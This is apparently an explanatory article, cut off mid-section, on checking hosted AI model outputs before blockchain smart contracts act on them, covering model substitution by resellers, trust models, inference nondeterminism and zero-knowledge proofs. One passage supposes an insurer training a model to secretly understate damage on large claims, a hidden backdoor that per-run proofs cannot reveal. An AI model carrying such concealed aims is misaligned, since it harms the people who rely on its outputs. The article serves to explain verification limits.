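# Trust-Based AI and Trustless Blockchains: How AI Outputs Can Be Checked and Settled On-Chain

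## What users of AI must trust, and what blockchains check instead

A hosted AI model runs on a company's computers. Users send it text, called a prompt, over the internet and get text back. Whoever runs those computers, called the operator, chooses which model answers, how it is configured, and what happens to the prompt afterwards. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers maintain together, each checking every entry, so no single company controls it. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, uses a blockchain to record payments. Ethereum and many later networks also run programs on theirs.

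Users of a hosted AI model must trust the operator about almost everything, while anyone willing to run a public blockchain's software can recompute its records from the beginning. Engineers have therefore proposed several ways of combining the two. In most of them, a program on a blockchain acts on a model's output only if it comes with evidence, such as a mathematical proof of the computation or a certificate from a special processor. Other proposals put an AI system's money in an account that limits its spending.

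### What the user of a hosted model cannot see

When a developer buys access to a well-known model from a reseller and asks whether a piece of code has a security flaw, the request names the model, but nothing in the reply establishes which model wrote it. Bruckner (2026) points out in *One Token Is Enough* that inference (running a trained model on an input to get an output) now often passes through providers, resellers and aggregators, any of which could swap in a cheaper model and keep the difference. In an earlier audit that Bruckner cites, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 were statistically incompatible with the reference weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

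Bruckner's own test relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When a model is asked many times for a random number between 1 and 100, it picks some numbers more often than others, and this pattern serves as its fingerprint. Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models on OpenRouter, a large aggregator, for $34.44 in total. In 10 of 34 cases where two providers offered the same model, their answers differed too much for the test to count them as the same model. The test could not distinguish one company's proprietary flagship from an open Qwen model, which anyone can download. The test is rough, and errs in 7.3% of cases when its threshold is set so that it wrongly passes different models as often as it wrongly flags identical ones.

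A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that sell AI coding assistants, whose providers may legitimately change the system prompt or switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning. It ran an honest service in nine permitted configurations and audited it with six published methods. Every method wrongly flagged the service as a substitute in at least one configuration, and three did so in every audit when reasoning was off. *CertClaim*'s own method compares a service with all the permitted configurations, and it separates honest services from substitutes far better than the older methods. But it needs honest samples of the claimed model, as does Bruckner's. For a closed model, those samples come from the vendor's own service, so these audits can check a reseller against the vendor, but users must still trust the vendor.

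The operator may also run the right model in an altered form. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examines the case of a provider that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the reference version's 16, which cuts costs and can change the answers. Whether an outside auditor can detect this depends on the model and the questions the auditor asks.

Users can get worse answers even when no one is cheating. In August 2025, a routing bug at Anthropic sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the bug affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change. About 30% of the people using its coding tool had at least one message misrouted. Users noticed the decline and sent in contradictory reports, but only Anthropic could see the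 routing and explain the cause.

The developer knows even less about what happens to the prompt. The provider may add its own instructions before the model sees it, and the developer cannot tell from the reply whether anyone kept a copy. The developer must also trust the bill. Providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word), and *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists overbilling for tokens among the abuses that an audit should catch. Finally, the model may be wrong about the security flaw even if it ran exactly as advertised.

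### How a blockchain works

Electronic payment used to require the same kind of trust as hosted AI, because an institution kept the records and everyone else relied on it. In 2008, Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* proposed a way to do without the institution, using mostly existing techniques.

The first part is the digital signature. Each user keeps a private key, which is a large secret number, and gives out a matching public key. Alice's software uses her private key to sign a message such as "this coin now belongs to Bob", and anyone with her public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the exact message. This stops anyone without her private key from spending her coin, but Alice can still sign the same coin over to Carol. A bank or mint usually prevents this double-spending by checking every payment and accepting only the first for each coin. Nakamoto instead proposed announcing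 every payment publicly and having the participants agree on the order.

Agreement on the order depends on a second tool, the hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Computers on the network, called nodes, gather new payments into batches called blocks, and each block includes the hash of the block before it. Altering an old payment changes its block's hash, so the hash stored in the next block no longer matches. Correcting the stored hash changes that block's own hash, so every later block would have to be changed too.

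Nakamoto required proof of work so that rewriting the payment history would take a lot of computation. Before a node can add a block, it must find a number that, when hashed with the block, gives a result starting with a set number of zeros. Finding that number takes many guesses, but checking it takes a single hash. Nodes that do this guessing are called miners. A miner who succeeds broadcasts the block and collects new coins and fees. Every other node then checks every payment in the block. If any payment is invalid or spends a coin twice, the node rejects the block. Otherwise, it starts work on the next block on top of it. If two versions of the history compete, nodes follow the longer one because it took more work to produce. This procedure for agreeing on a single history is called consensus.

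The repeated checking matters as much as the voting. *Notes on Scalable Blockchain Protocols* (Buterin, 2015) points out that even an attacker who controlled every node taking part in consensus would find it almost impossible to get an invalid transaction accepted, because each of the other nodes on the network processes every transaction itself. This repetition keeps capacity low, because adding computers adds more checking without making the network faster.

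A Bitcoin payment never becomes strictly final, because a longer chain can always displace the block that holds it. Let $p$ be the probability that honest nodes (those that follow the rules) find the next block, and $q$ the probability that an attacker does. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker who is $z$ blocks behind will eventually catch up with probability $(q/p)^z$ if $q$ is smaller than $p$, and with certainty otherwise. An attacker with a tenth of the computing power who is five blocks behind has 1 chance in 59,049 of catching up. The risk to a shopkeeper is higher, because the buyer may have been secretly building a rival chain while the shopkeeper waited. Allowing for this, Nakamoto put the risk from this attacker after five blocks at just under 0.1%. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so the wait is under an hour. For the same assurance, the shopkeeper must wait for 24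 blocks (four hours) if the attacker has 30% of the computing power, and for 340 blocks (more than two days) if the attacker has 45%.

Ethereum switched in 2022 to proof of stake, a scheme that relies on money instead of computing power. The computers that propose and vote on blocks, called validators, put down a deposit, or stake, and their votes count in proportion to it. Decentralized Thoughts' *The threshold adversary* (2019) treats both schemes as ways to base an open network on a bounded resource that an attacker would have to buy up. Stake allows a firmer kind of finality. A block becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for it. Any two groups of that size overlap by at least a third of the stake, so two conflicting blocks can both become final only if validators holding at least that much vote for both. The protocol destroys part or all of those validators'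 deposits, a penalty known as slashing.

Blockchains can enforce agreements more complex than simple payments. Szabo (1997), in *The Idea of Smart Contracts*, proposed building contract terms into hardware and software so that breaking them would be expensive, and described the vending machine as a primitive ancestor of such contracts. On Ethereum, a smart contract is a program whose code and balance are stored in the shared record. When a user sends a transaction that calls the program, every validating computer runs it on the same input and must get the same result. Because every machine repeats every step, Ethereum measures computation and data in units called gas, and the sender pays for what the program uses. A payment made by the contract is settled once its block is final.

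### What "trustless" means

Buterin (2015) remarked in *Visions, Part 2* that blockchain enthusiasts asked for the technology's main advantage will probably reply that "it does not require trust". Nakamoto's claim was more limited. The paper proposes a payment system based on "cryptographic proof instead of trust", which removes the need to trust a particular institution. Its introduction adds the condition that honest nodes must together control more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers.

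In security engineering, a "trusted third party" is an outsider that a design relies on to behave properly. The computer scientist Nick Szabo (2001) argued in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* that including such a party in a design creates a security hole that is very expensive to plug. His example was the certificate authorities that vouch for the identity of websites. The security software cost each user a few dollars, while Verisign, the best-known authority, could charge several hundred for a certificate. Szabo recommended replacing the verb "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", following a suggestion by Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others. In those terms, the developer in the earlier example, who trusts the reseller to run the right model, is vulnerable to the reseller on that point, and to the vendor behind it.

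Szabo also conceded that no protocol is wholly free of such assumptions. "Trustless" can therefore only mean that any participant can check the system without relying on a particular operator, if certain other conditions hold.

One of those things is the honest majority, which can depend on a few pools in which miners combine their machines. *Blockchain as a confidence machine* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2020) reports that the three largest Bitcoin pools controlled nearly half the computing power in September 2019. It also describes how a mismatch between two versions of the software split Bitcoin's blockchain in two in 2013. The largest pools agreed among themselves to move back to the old branch, in effect carrying out a majority attack for benign reasons. Nakamoto noted that a dishonest majority could take back its own recent payments but could not create coins from nothing or spend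 other people's, because nodes that check blocks for themselves would refuse them.

Few people check for themselves. Nakamoto described a lighter method, in which the user's software keeps only a summary of each block and looks for evidence that the network accepted a payment. This software relies on the majority to judge whether the payment was valid, so an attacker who overpowers the network can make it accept invented transactions.

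The code also has to be sound. In 2016 an attacker drained money from an investment fund called The DAO through a flaw in its smart contract, and the validating computers all ran the flawed program as written. The cryptography behind signatures and hashes has to be sound as well, and some of it is now in doubt as AI systems find weaknesses in algorithms in current use. Users also depend on their wallet, the software that holds their keys and shows them what they are about to sign. A malicious or broken wallet can give away all of a user's assets even when the blockchain works correctly.

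Finally, users must trust whoever can change the rules. The developers of many smart contracts hold a key that lets them replace the code. The rules of the blockchain itself can also change. In a talk transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Bitcoin mining and security models*, the Bitcoin developer Matt Corallo said that holders ultimately trust the wider community not to rewrite the rules, for instance by raising the limit of 21 million coins.

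Some of these assumptions are much stronger than others. Buterin proposed a way to grade them in a 2020 essay on trust models, still available on HackerNoon as *Do trust models deserve their title*. He defines trust as any assumption about how other people will behave, and first asks how many people must behave as expected, out of how many.

| Trust model | The system works if | Example |
|---|---|---|
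| 1 of 1 | the one actor in charge behaves as expected | any centralized service |
| N of N | every one of many actors does, with no backup | the case Buterin calls dystopian |
| N/2 of N | a majority does | a blockchain's miners or validators |
| Few of N | some small, fixed number does | checks that a block's data is available |
| 1 of N | at least one does | a system where anyone can expose a false result |
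| 0 of N | nobody else has to | checking a block on one's own computer |

Buterin also asks what motive the actors need, since it is safer to rely on profit-seeking than on altruism, and what happens if they fail. In a liveness failure, the user temporarily cannot do something, such as withdraw money. A safety failure is worse, because something happens that the design was meant to prevent. A hosted model is 1 of 1 for both liveness and safety, because its operator can go offline and can also serve the wrong model unnoticed. A smart contract is also 1 of 1 if a single company holds the key to replace its code, even if thousands of validators run the underlying blockchain.

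### Does a blockchain remove trust or move it?

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks this vocabulary is misleading. In *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*, Schneier (2019) argues that societies get people to behave in trustworthy ways through morals, reputation, institutions with rules, and security systems such as locks and audits. Banks rely on all four. Blockchains rely much more on security systems, so their users depend on cryptography, software and networks, and have nobody to appeal to when one of these fails. An owner can lose everything because of a forgotten password or a bug in a contract. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak lost $70,000 in bitcoin to a scammer because, according to Schneier, he forgot that bitcoin payments, unlike bank payments, cannot be reversed.

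Schneier adds that in practice people trust institutions anyway. They choose wallets and exchanges by reputation, a few miners dominate, and people step in when something goes badly wrong. After the DAO theft, most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that undid it, while a minority refused and kept the old record. Such a change of rules from outside the system is called a hard fork. Schneier concludes that almost nobody needs a public blockchain, though that also depends on costs. *Blockchain Economics* (Abadi and Brunnermeier, 2022) describes the change in similar but more neutral terms, as shifting the trust problem from the ledger's owner to a decentralized group of record-keepers who also need incentives to behave.

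De Filippi and colleagues accept that blockchains still require trust but think they also offer something new, a way to produce confidence. Trusting someone means relying on them while knowing they could let you down. Confidence is the expectation that a system will keep working as it has, like that of an airline passenger who knows nothing about engines. Open code and public records make a blockchain predictable and so produce confidence, which is why they call it a "confidence machine". That confidence still requires some trust, however slight, in each of at least four groups: the big economic players such as mining pools and exchanges, the core developers, the holders and users, and the regulators.

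Defenders of blockchains make more modest claims than the advertising. Buterin writes in the same essay that blockchain applications are never fully trustless, only closer to it or further away. Arbitrum's *Trust-efficient design*, from the developers of a network built on top of Ethereum, treats each trust assumption as a drawback that a designer may accept if the benefit is large enough. These defenders would answer Schneier that moving trust can be very valuable, depending on where it goes. If a system needs only one honest party out of many, a user can leave a dishonest party for another, while the customer of a single operator has no alternative. Szabo had similarly argued earlier that replacing a complicated third party with a simpler one plus some mathematics was already a big win.

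That seems right but incomplete. It accounts for several of Schneier's examples, since a hacked exchange is the failure of a single trusted company, the arrangement blockchains were supposed to replace. But it doesn't address the loss of recourse. Irreversible payment was the purpose of Nakamoto's design, because reversals let buyers defraud sellers and force merchants to be suspicious of their customers. Schneier points to the people who lose their savings because payments can't be reversed. Which of them is right depends on how often the payments were mistakes, and that is a difficult question for anyone who wants a contract to pay out based on an AI model's output.

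### Execution, quality and aims

If a bitcoin payment has a valid signature and spends a coin that nobody has spent before, there is little else to check. An AI output raises three questions. The first is execution integrity, which is whether a stated model really produced the stated output from the stated input. The second is answer quality, which is whether the output is true, fair or useful. The third is whether the model's aims, meaning the goals its training has disposed it to pursue, are acceptable to the people who rely on it.

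Sales material tends to run these together. Chainlink, a company whose oracle services bring outside facts to smart contracts, explains in Chainlink's *Verifiable AI vs Trusted AI* that cryptographic proofs can guarantee that a specific model was executed correctly. Further down, the same article has the proofs ensuring that "outputs are accurate". The second statement does not follow from the first. (A notice at the end says that a language model generated the text or substantially helped with it.)

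Suppose an insurer sells drought insurance through a smart contract. The contract holds the insurer's money and pays a farmer if a particular model classifies the wheat in a satellite image of the farm as failed. The insurer has published a commitment to the model, a short cryptographic fingerprint that binds the insurer to one set of weights without revealing them.

In one season, the model runs exactly as promised, and a proof confirms it. But green weeds have grown over the dead wheat, and the model classifies the crop as healthy. The farmer goes unpaid because the answer is wrong, even though execution integrity holds and nobody built the model to cheat. In another season, the operator secretly runs a smaller model to save money, and it correctly classifies the crop as failed. The farmer gets the right answer, but the claim that the promised model ran is false, even though that model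 may have been built honestly.

Now suppose that the insurer trained the promised model to play down the damage whenever a claim exceeds a certain sum. This year's claim is small. The promised model runs, the proof checks out, and the report is correct. Only the aims are bad, and nothing about this year's transaction would reveal it. ("Aims" is a loose word for a program that reads images. It fits better when the AI system plans and acts for itself.)

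The three claims need different kinds of evidence. Execution can be checked with a mathematical proof or by running the computation again. To check whether the wheat died, someone or something has to look at the field. A model's aims concern what it would do with inputs it hasn't yet received, so a proof about one run provides almost no evidence about them. A commitment to the model's weights helps a little, because testers can examine the same weights that the contract will later rely on, if the insurer gives them access.

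Rules can also limit the damage from bad aims that nobody has discovered. Buterin wrote in 2016 that researchers in blockchain economics and in AI safety face the same problem of governing a very smart and unpredictable system with a simple and inflexible one (quoted in Flashbots' *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol*, 2023). The drought contract, for example, could give every farmer a week to call in a human inspector, whatever the model reports, and hold the insurer's money until the week is over.

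## How an AI output reaches a smart contract

The drought contract acts on a model's output, but the model runs on somebody's server. The same would be true of a lending contract, a program that holds money from many lenders and lends it to borrowers who deposit collateral (assets the contract can sell if they don't repay). Suppose its designers want a language model to read each borrower's record and return a risk score from 0 to 100. A borrower who wants $10,000 must deposit $12,000 of collateral if the score is 30 or less, and $15,000 if it is higher. The contract can easily apply that rule, but it cannot run the model, because the computation would cost far too much and the validating computers might disagree about the score.

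### What one token would cost on Ethereum

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, it multiplies every one of its weights by a number derived from the text so far and adds the product to a running total. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, therefore performs about 7 billion multiplications and as many additions per token. Ethereum charges 5 gas for a multiplication and 3 for an addition, so the arithmetic alone comes to

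$$7\times10^{9}\times(5+3)=56\times10^{9}\ \text{gas per token.}$$

Each block has room for a limited amount of gas. Ethereum's validators raised the limit from 45 million to 60 million in November 2025, according to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*. A new block arrives every 12 seconds, which gives

$$\frac{56\times10^{9}}{60\times10^{6}}\approx 933\ \text{blocks},\qquad 933\times12\ \text{seconds}\approx 3.1\ \text{hours.}$$

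One token would therefore take up the whole network for more than three hours, not counting the work of loading the weights or storing intermediate results. Each prompt token needs about as much arithmetic as an answer token, so if the borrower's record is 500 tokens long, scoring it would take about 65 days, even if the model replied with a single number.

Nobody could buy that much space. Ethereum's base fee, the minimum price of a unit of gas, rises by an eighth after every full block. After 100 consecutive full blocks, or 20 minutes, it would be about 130,000 times its starting level. Ethereum also caps a single transaction at 16,777,216 gas, a limit that Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024) proposed in *EIP-7825*, so the arithmetic for one token would need at least 3,338 transactions, each saving its partial results for the next.

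Ethereum's capacity is growing, but not by enough. Its developers have agreed on a limit of at least 200 million gas after their next upgrade, Glamsterdam, as yyctrader reported in *Glamsterdam Upgrade Set To Triple Ethereum's Execution Capacity*. That would cut the time per token to 56 minutes. In December 2026 the upgrade was still on test networks, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2026). Faster blockchains would cut the time further, but all their validators would still repeat the same work.

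A small model, however, takes little gas to run on-chain. A scoring formula with 20 weights needs only 160 gas of arithmetic. A lender satisfied with such a formula can put it in the contract, where anyone can check it like any other code.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Even if gas were free, the validators would all have to get the same score. Each validator hashes the record that results from a block's transactions, so if their scores differed by a single digit, they could not agree on the block. Language models on ordinary servers do not reproduce their outputs that exactly.

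One cause is deliberate randomness. A model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the server usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. This randomness is easy to remove by always taking the most probable token, a setting known as temperature 0, or by having everyone start the random-number generator from the same number, called the seed.

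Yet answers vary even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 experiment in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

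The variation starts with rounding. Computers usually store fractional numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. A machine that keeps three digits, for example, can get two different totals when it adds 100 and four copies of 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, and repeats this three more times, so the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, and then 101.6, which it rounds to 102. If this total is the model's rating of one candidate for the next token, and a rival candidate has a rating of 101, the order of addition decides which token wins. Precision this low is common in AI, where the 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps between two and three digits.

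The order changes because of how graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, add up long lists of numbers. They split each list among many cores and then combine the partial totals. Small programs called kernels control the splitting. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the answers rarely vary because cores finish in an unpredictable order, which is the cause engineers often blamed. When a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data, it gets exactly the same result.

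The batch size does vary, because a server processes many users' requests together and their number depends on how busy the server is. The software chooses kernels, and how they split their sums, to suit the batch size. A borrower's risk score can therefore depend on how many other users sent requests at the same time.

Most of the resulting differences only affect wording, but some change the answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a Qwen model and a Llama model at temperature 0 while the server was lightly loaded, busy and overloaded. The text of the Qwen model's solution changed with the load on 790 problems, and its final answer changed on 33. The Llama model's text changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16. Such rare changes in the answer may not matter in a chat, but in the lending contract, a change from 30 to 31 requires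 the borrower to post another $3,000 in collateral.

A model's responses can also depend on the hardware and software it runs on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of GPUs can change the responses significantly. The effect is especially strong in models that reason at length before answering, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

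Cankaya (2026) varied these causes one at a time in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. Different physical cards of the same GPU model gave identical results. Moving between two major versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1–5%. Real randomness, where the same machine gives different results for the same batch, appeared only with certain kernels that unpack compressed weights. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave identical results each time with one such kernel but not with another. Anyone who knows the full setup can therefore predict most of the variation, but a blockchain's validators choose their own machines and would rarely have the same setup.

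### What repeatable answers cost

A contract could tolerate small differences by accepting, for example, any score within two points of the one a second computer gets. But a dishonest operator could then cheat within that range, for instance by reporting 30 when the model had produced 32 to favour a friend. Requiring exact agreement prevents this, which is one reason engineers have worked on achieving it.

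Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels to group a request's numbers the same way at any batch size. The 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate test, a server with one GPU answered 1,000 short requests in 26 seconds with its normal software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after one improvement. The company had done little to optimize the code, and the matrix multiplications alone lost only about 20% of their speed.

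The slowdown also affects other customers. *LLM-42 (2026)* found that when one request that needed a repeatable answer joined a batch of ordinary ones, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and its throughput fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second.

More recent kernels have much less overhead. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its own for the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). When a server has few requests, spreading each request's sums over several groups of cores is faster, but it normally changes the order of addition. DeepSeek wrote one kernel that spreads the sums and another that keeps each request on a single group, and designed both to add in the same order. The company reports "minimal performance overhead" but gives no percentage.

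Xin and colleagues kept most of the fast kernels and fixed only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal, while the repeatable modes built into two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. This speed depends on tuning the system for the expected traffic. With settings tuned for a different kind of traffic, one test took 4.17 times as long.

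These developers had their own reasons to want repeatable results. Much of a model's later training consists of generating answers and learning from them, which can go wrong if the generating and training software round differently. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, a training run with standard software collapsed, while the same run with matching arithmetic stayed stable. AI companies may therefore adopt repeatable kernels whether or not anyone connects their models to a blockchain.

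Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a different approach, intended for checking whether countries keep agreements on AI development. The operator leaves the fast kernels alone and records five facts:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights
- how the work was divided among GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it usually takes one whole number per step. A checker with these facts can repeat the computation exactly on the same type of GPU. Cankaya also wrote software that imitates a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. It reproduced all 71 million intermediate values for one part of a small Qwen model without an error. So far the software imitates only Nvidia chips and handles only models that use all their weights for every token, which excludes most of the largest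 models.

All these methods require the checker to reproduce a particular setup. Xin and colleagues' results, for instance, match only on the same type of deployment with the same fixed settings. The methods do not make the arithmetic cheaper on a blockchain, but they allow one operator to run the model on a normal server and someone else to repeat the run later and compare the results exactly.

### From request to settlement

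Most proposals for connecting models to contracts keep the model off the blockchain and put only the checking on it. The operator publishes a commitment to the model, the contract records a request, and the operator runs the model elsewhere and returns the output with evidence. The contract checks the evidence before moving any money. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which outsiders can challenge and repeat an operator's work. They think such checks are most valuable when an output triggers an irreversible action or settles a dispute between parties who distrust each other. A loan to a stranger is an example of the first case, since the lenders may never recover the money.

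The lending contract's developers first store a commitment to the model in the contract. A hash of the weights is not enough, because the same weights can give different answers on a different setup. Requests in EigenAI also specify the software package, GPU type, driver version and rule for choosing tokens. The design in *AZR* (Virani, 2026) also requires operators to follow a single published rounding convention. Otherwise, an honest operator's answer could fail a mathematical check because the operator's software rounded differently.

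The commitment offers no protection if the developers can replace the model immediately. A one-week delay before a new model takes effect would give lenders time to withdraw their money.

A borrower, Ana, applies for $10,000. The contract writes an entry in the blockchain's log, which outside programs can watch. It cannot contact the operator's server directly, because every validator would have to make the same call and could get a different reply. The entry gives the request number, Ana's account, the collateral she offers, and the number of the last block whose data the model may use. Fixing that block stops the operator from waiting until Ana's record looks worse. If the model samples its answers, the entry must also fix the seed, because otherwise the operator could rerun the model with different seeds until it gave the desired score.

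Ana's payment history is already on the blockchain, so anyone can confirm that the operator gave the model the right data. If the model also needs her salary, which is not on the blockchain, the contract has to rely on an oracle, and even the best evidence about the model's run cannot show whether the salary figure is true. Privacy is also a problem, because everyone can read the log. Ana can send her private documents to the operator and have the contract record only a hash of them, but anyone who later wants to repeat the run needs the documents too. EigenAI addresses this by publishing the request and output in encrypted form and releasing the key only to approved software on special hardware.

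The operator's software sees the log entry, assembles the prompt and runs the model on a GPU as usual. Suppose the score is 27. In EigenAI, the operator would then publish a signed receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, the identity of the model, and a pointer to the encrypted data. The signature shows who made the claim but not that it is true, which takes one of three kinds of evidence:

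- A **zero-knowledge proof** lets the contract check mathematically that the committed model produced the score.
- With **re-computation**, other people can run the model again and object if they get a different score.
- A **hardware certificate** is a statement, signed by a special processor, that it ran the committed software to produce the score.

Before checking whether the evidence is valid, the contract confirms that the evidence belongs to this loan by comparing the model, request number and input with the ones it recorded earlier. Otherwise, an operator could submit valid evidence about another borrower, or reuse Ana's from last year, when lending to her was less risky. If everything matches and the evidence is valid, the contract applies its rule. Since 27 is below the threshold and Ana has deposited $12,000, it sends her the $10,000.

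The contract also needs a rule for when no valid evidence arrives. It can cancel the request after a day and return Ana's collateral. An operator who goes offline could then delay her loan but not take her collateral, so this would be a liveness failure rather than a safety failure.

How long Ana waits depends on the type of evidence. A contract can check a proof or a certificate and pay in the same transaction, although producing a proof for a large model may take hours. With re-computation, the contract has to leave time for objections before it pays. According to Virani, this period is seven days on Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum.

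Ana might accept a week's delay, but the lenders could not if the price of her collateral were falling. The contract would have to sell the collateral before it was worth less than the loan, and if the sale depends on a model's score, that score cannot take a week to arrive. Virani warns that if an autonomous agent relies on a wrong output for a six-figure sale of this kind, the loss is immediate and irreversible.

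Virani therefore proposes choosing the evidence for each request. The system would rate a request by the money at stake, its exposure to attack and the sensitivity of its data, and then use the cheapest check that is strong enough. A $200 loan might need only a certificate, while a $50,000 loan might need a proof. This saves money on small loans, but it gives a dishonest borrower a reason to split one large loan into many small ones. To prevent that, the contract would have to add up everything a borrower owes before choosing the check, which is hard because a borrower can open as many accounts as they like.

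## Zero-knowledge proofs that a given model produced an output

A zero-knowledge proof would let the lending contract accept Ana's score of 27 without trusting the operator or having anyone else run the model. The operator runs the model, saves the intermediate numbers, and uses them to compute a file called the proof. Anyone who has the proof, the commitment to the weights, Ana's record and the score can check that the committed model gives that score for that record. Cryptographers call the operator the prover, and the person or contract that checks the proof the verifier. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the score reveals.

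The verifier also does far less work than the model did, even though one wrong multiplication among billions could change the score. The verifier can still catch such an error because the prover must fix the whole record before learning where it will be tested, and the mathematics spreads any single error so widely that almost every random test exposes it.

### Fixing the weights

The prover first commits to the weights, using a commitment that it can open at a single position. A plain hash would also bind the operator to the weights, but a verifier would have to download all of them to check anything about them. One common method starts with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant values so that changing one weight changes most of the encoded list. The prover hashes the encoded values in small groups, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This structure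 is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is the commitment. To open one position, the prover reveals the values there and the hashes that connect them to the top, about 30 in a tree with a billion groups.

### Turning the model into whole-number arithmetic

GPUs compute with rounded fractions, which proof systems handle badly. Proof systems instead use a finite field, the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for a prime $p$, in which results wrap around when they reach $p$. If $p$ is 97, then 50 + 60 is 13, because 110 exceeds 97 by 13. Addition and multiplication in a field are exact, so changing the order of additions doesn't change the result, unlike on a GPU.

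To fit a model into the field, developers multiply its weights by a scale factor and round them to whole numbers, a step called quantization. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.3172 becomes 32. The field's prime must be larger than the range of totals the model can reach, or two different totals could look the same after wrapping around. The proof covers the whole-number model, whose answers can differ from the original's.

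### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix products, in which a grid of weights multiplies a grid of numbers computed from the text. Take a tiny case:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\1&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\2&6\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}16&20\\13&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $A$ holds four weights, $B$ holds two numbers for each of two tokens, and the prover claims that $C$ is the product $AB$. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test such a claim without multiplying the matrices. The verifier picks two random numbers, say $r=(3,7)$, and multiplies each matrix by them:

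$$Br=(22,\,48),\qquad A(Br)=(188,\,214),\qquad Cr=(188,\,214).$$

The last two results agree, as they must if $C$ is correct. If the prover had changed the 20 in $C$ to 21, $Cr$ would be $(195,\,214)$, and the mismatch would expose the error unless the second random number were 0. If the prover instead falsified both entries of a row, the errors could cancel. But for any first random number, only one value of the second makes them cancel, so the errors would go undetected with probability $1/p$.

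For matrices this small, the test takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to compute the product itself. But multiplying two 4,000 × 4,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 billion multiplications, while the test takes 48 million.

### Sum-check

Freivalds' test still requires the verifier to read the weights. Sum-check, a procedure that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed around 1990, removes that requirement by reducing a claim about a whole matrix to a claim about one number.

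Label the rows and columns of each matrix 0 and 1. Each matrix then has a simple formula that gives its entries when the variables are 0 or 1, and that also has values everywhere else:

$$A(x,b)=(1-x)(2+b)+x(1+3b)$$
$$B(b,y)=(1-b)(5-4y)+b(2+4y)$$
$$C(x,y)=(1-x)(16+4y)+x(13+12y)$$

If $C$ is the correct product, then $C(x,y)=A(x,0)B(0,y)+A(x,1)B(1,y)$ for every $x$ and $y$. The verifier picks a random point, say $x=3$ and $y=2$, and calculates from the claimed result that $C(3,2)=63$. The prover now has to show that the two terms on the right add up to 63. It sends a formula for the terms:

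$$g(b)=A(3,b)\,B(b,2)=91b^2-34b+3.$$

The verifier checks that $g(0)+g(1)=3+60=63$, which matches the claimed value. To check that the formula for $g$ is correct, the verifier picks a random $b$, say 5, and computes $g(5)=2108$. The prover must then show that $A(3,5)$ is 34 and $B(5,2)$ is 62, whose product is 2108.

If the prover had changed the 20 to 21, $C(3,2)$ would be 59. The correct formula adds up to 63, so the prover would have to send a false one that adds up to 59. Two different formulas of this kind agree at two points at most, so a random $b$ exposes the false one with a probability of at least $1-2/p$.

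The prover supports $A(3,5)=34$ by opening the commitment to the weights. $B(5,2)=62$ depends on the output of the model's previous layer, so the prover runs sum-check on that layer and works back until the remaining claims are only about Ana's record, which the verifier has. Larger matrices need more rounds. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum over 4,096 ($2^{12}$) columns takes 12 rounds. One inference in FlashProve, a recent system from Anthropic, involves about 2,000 runs of sum-check, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026).

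Numbers such as 34 would gradually leak information about the weights. To prevent this, the prover mixes random values into the committed data and the formulas so that everything the verifier sees looks random.

### Functions that are not sums and products

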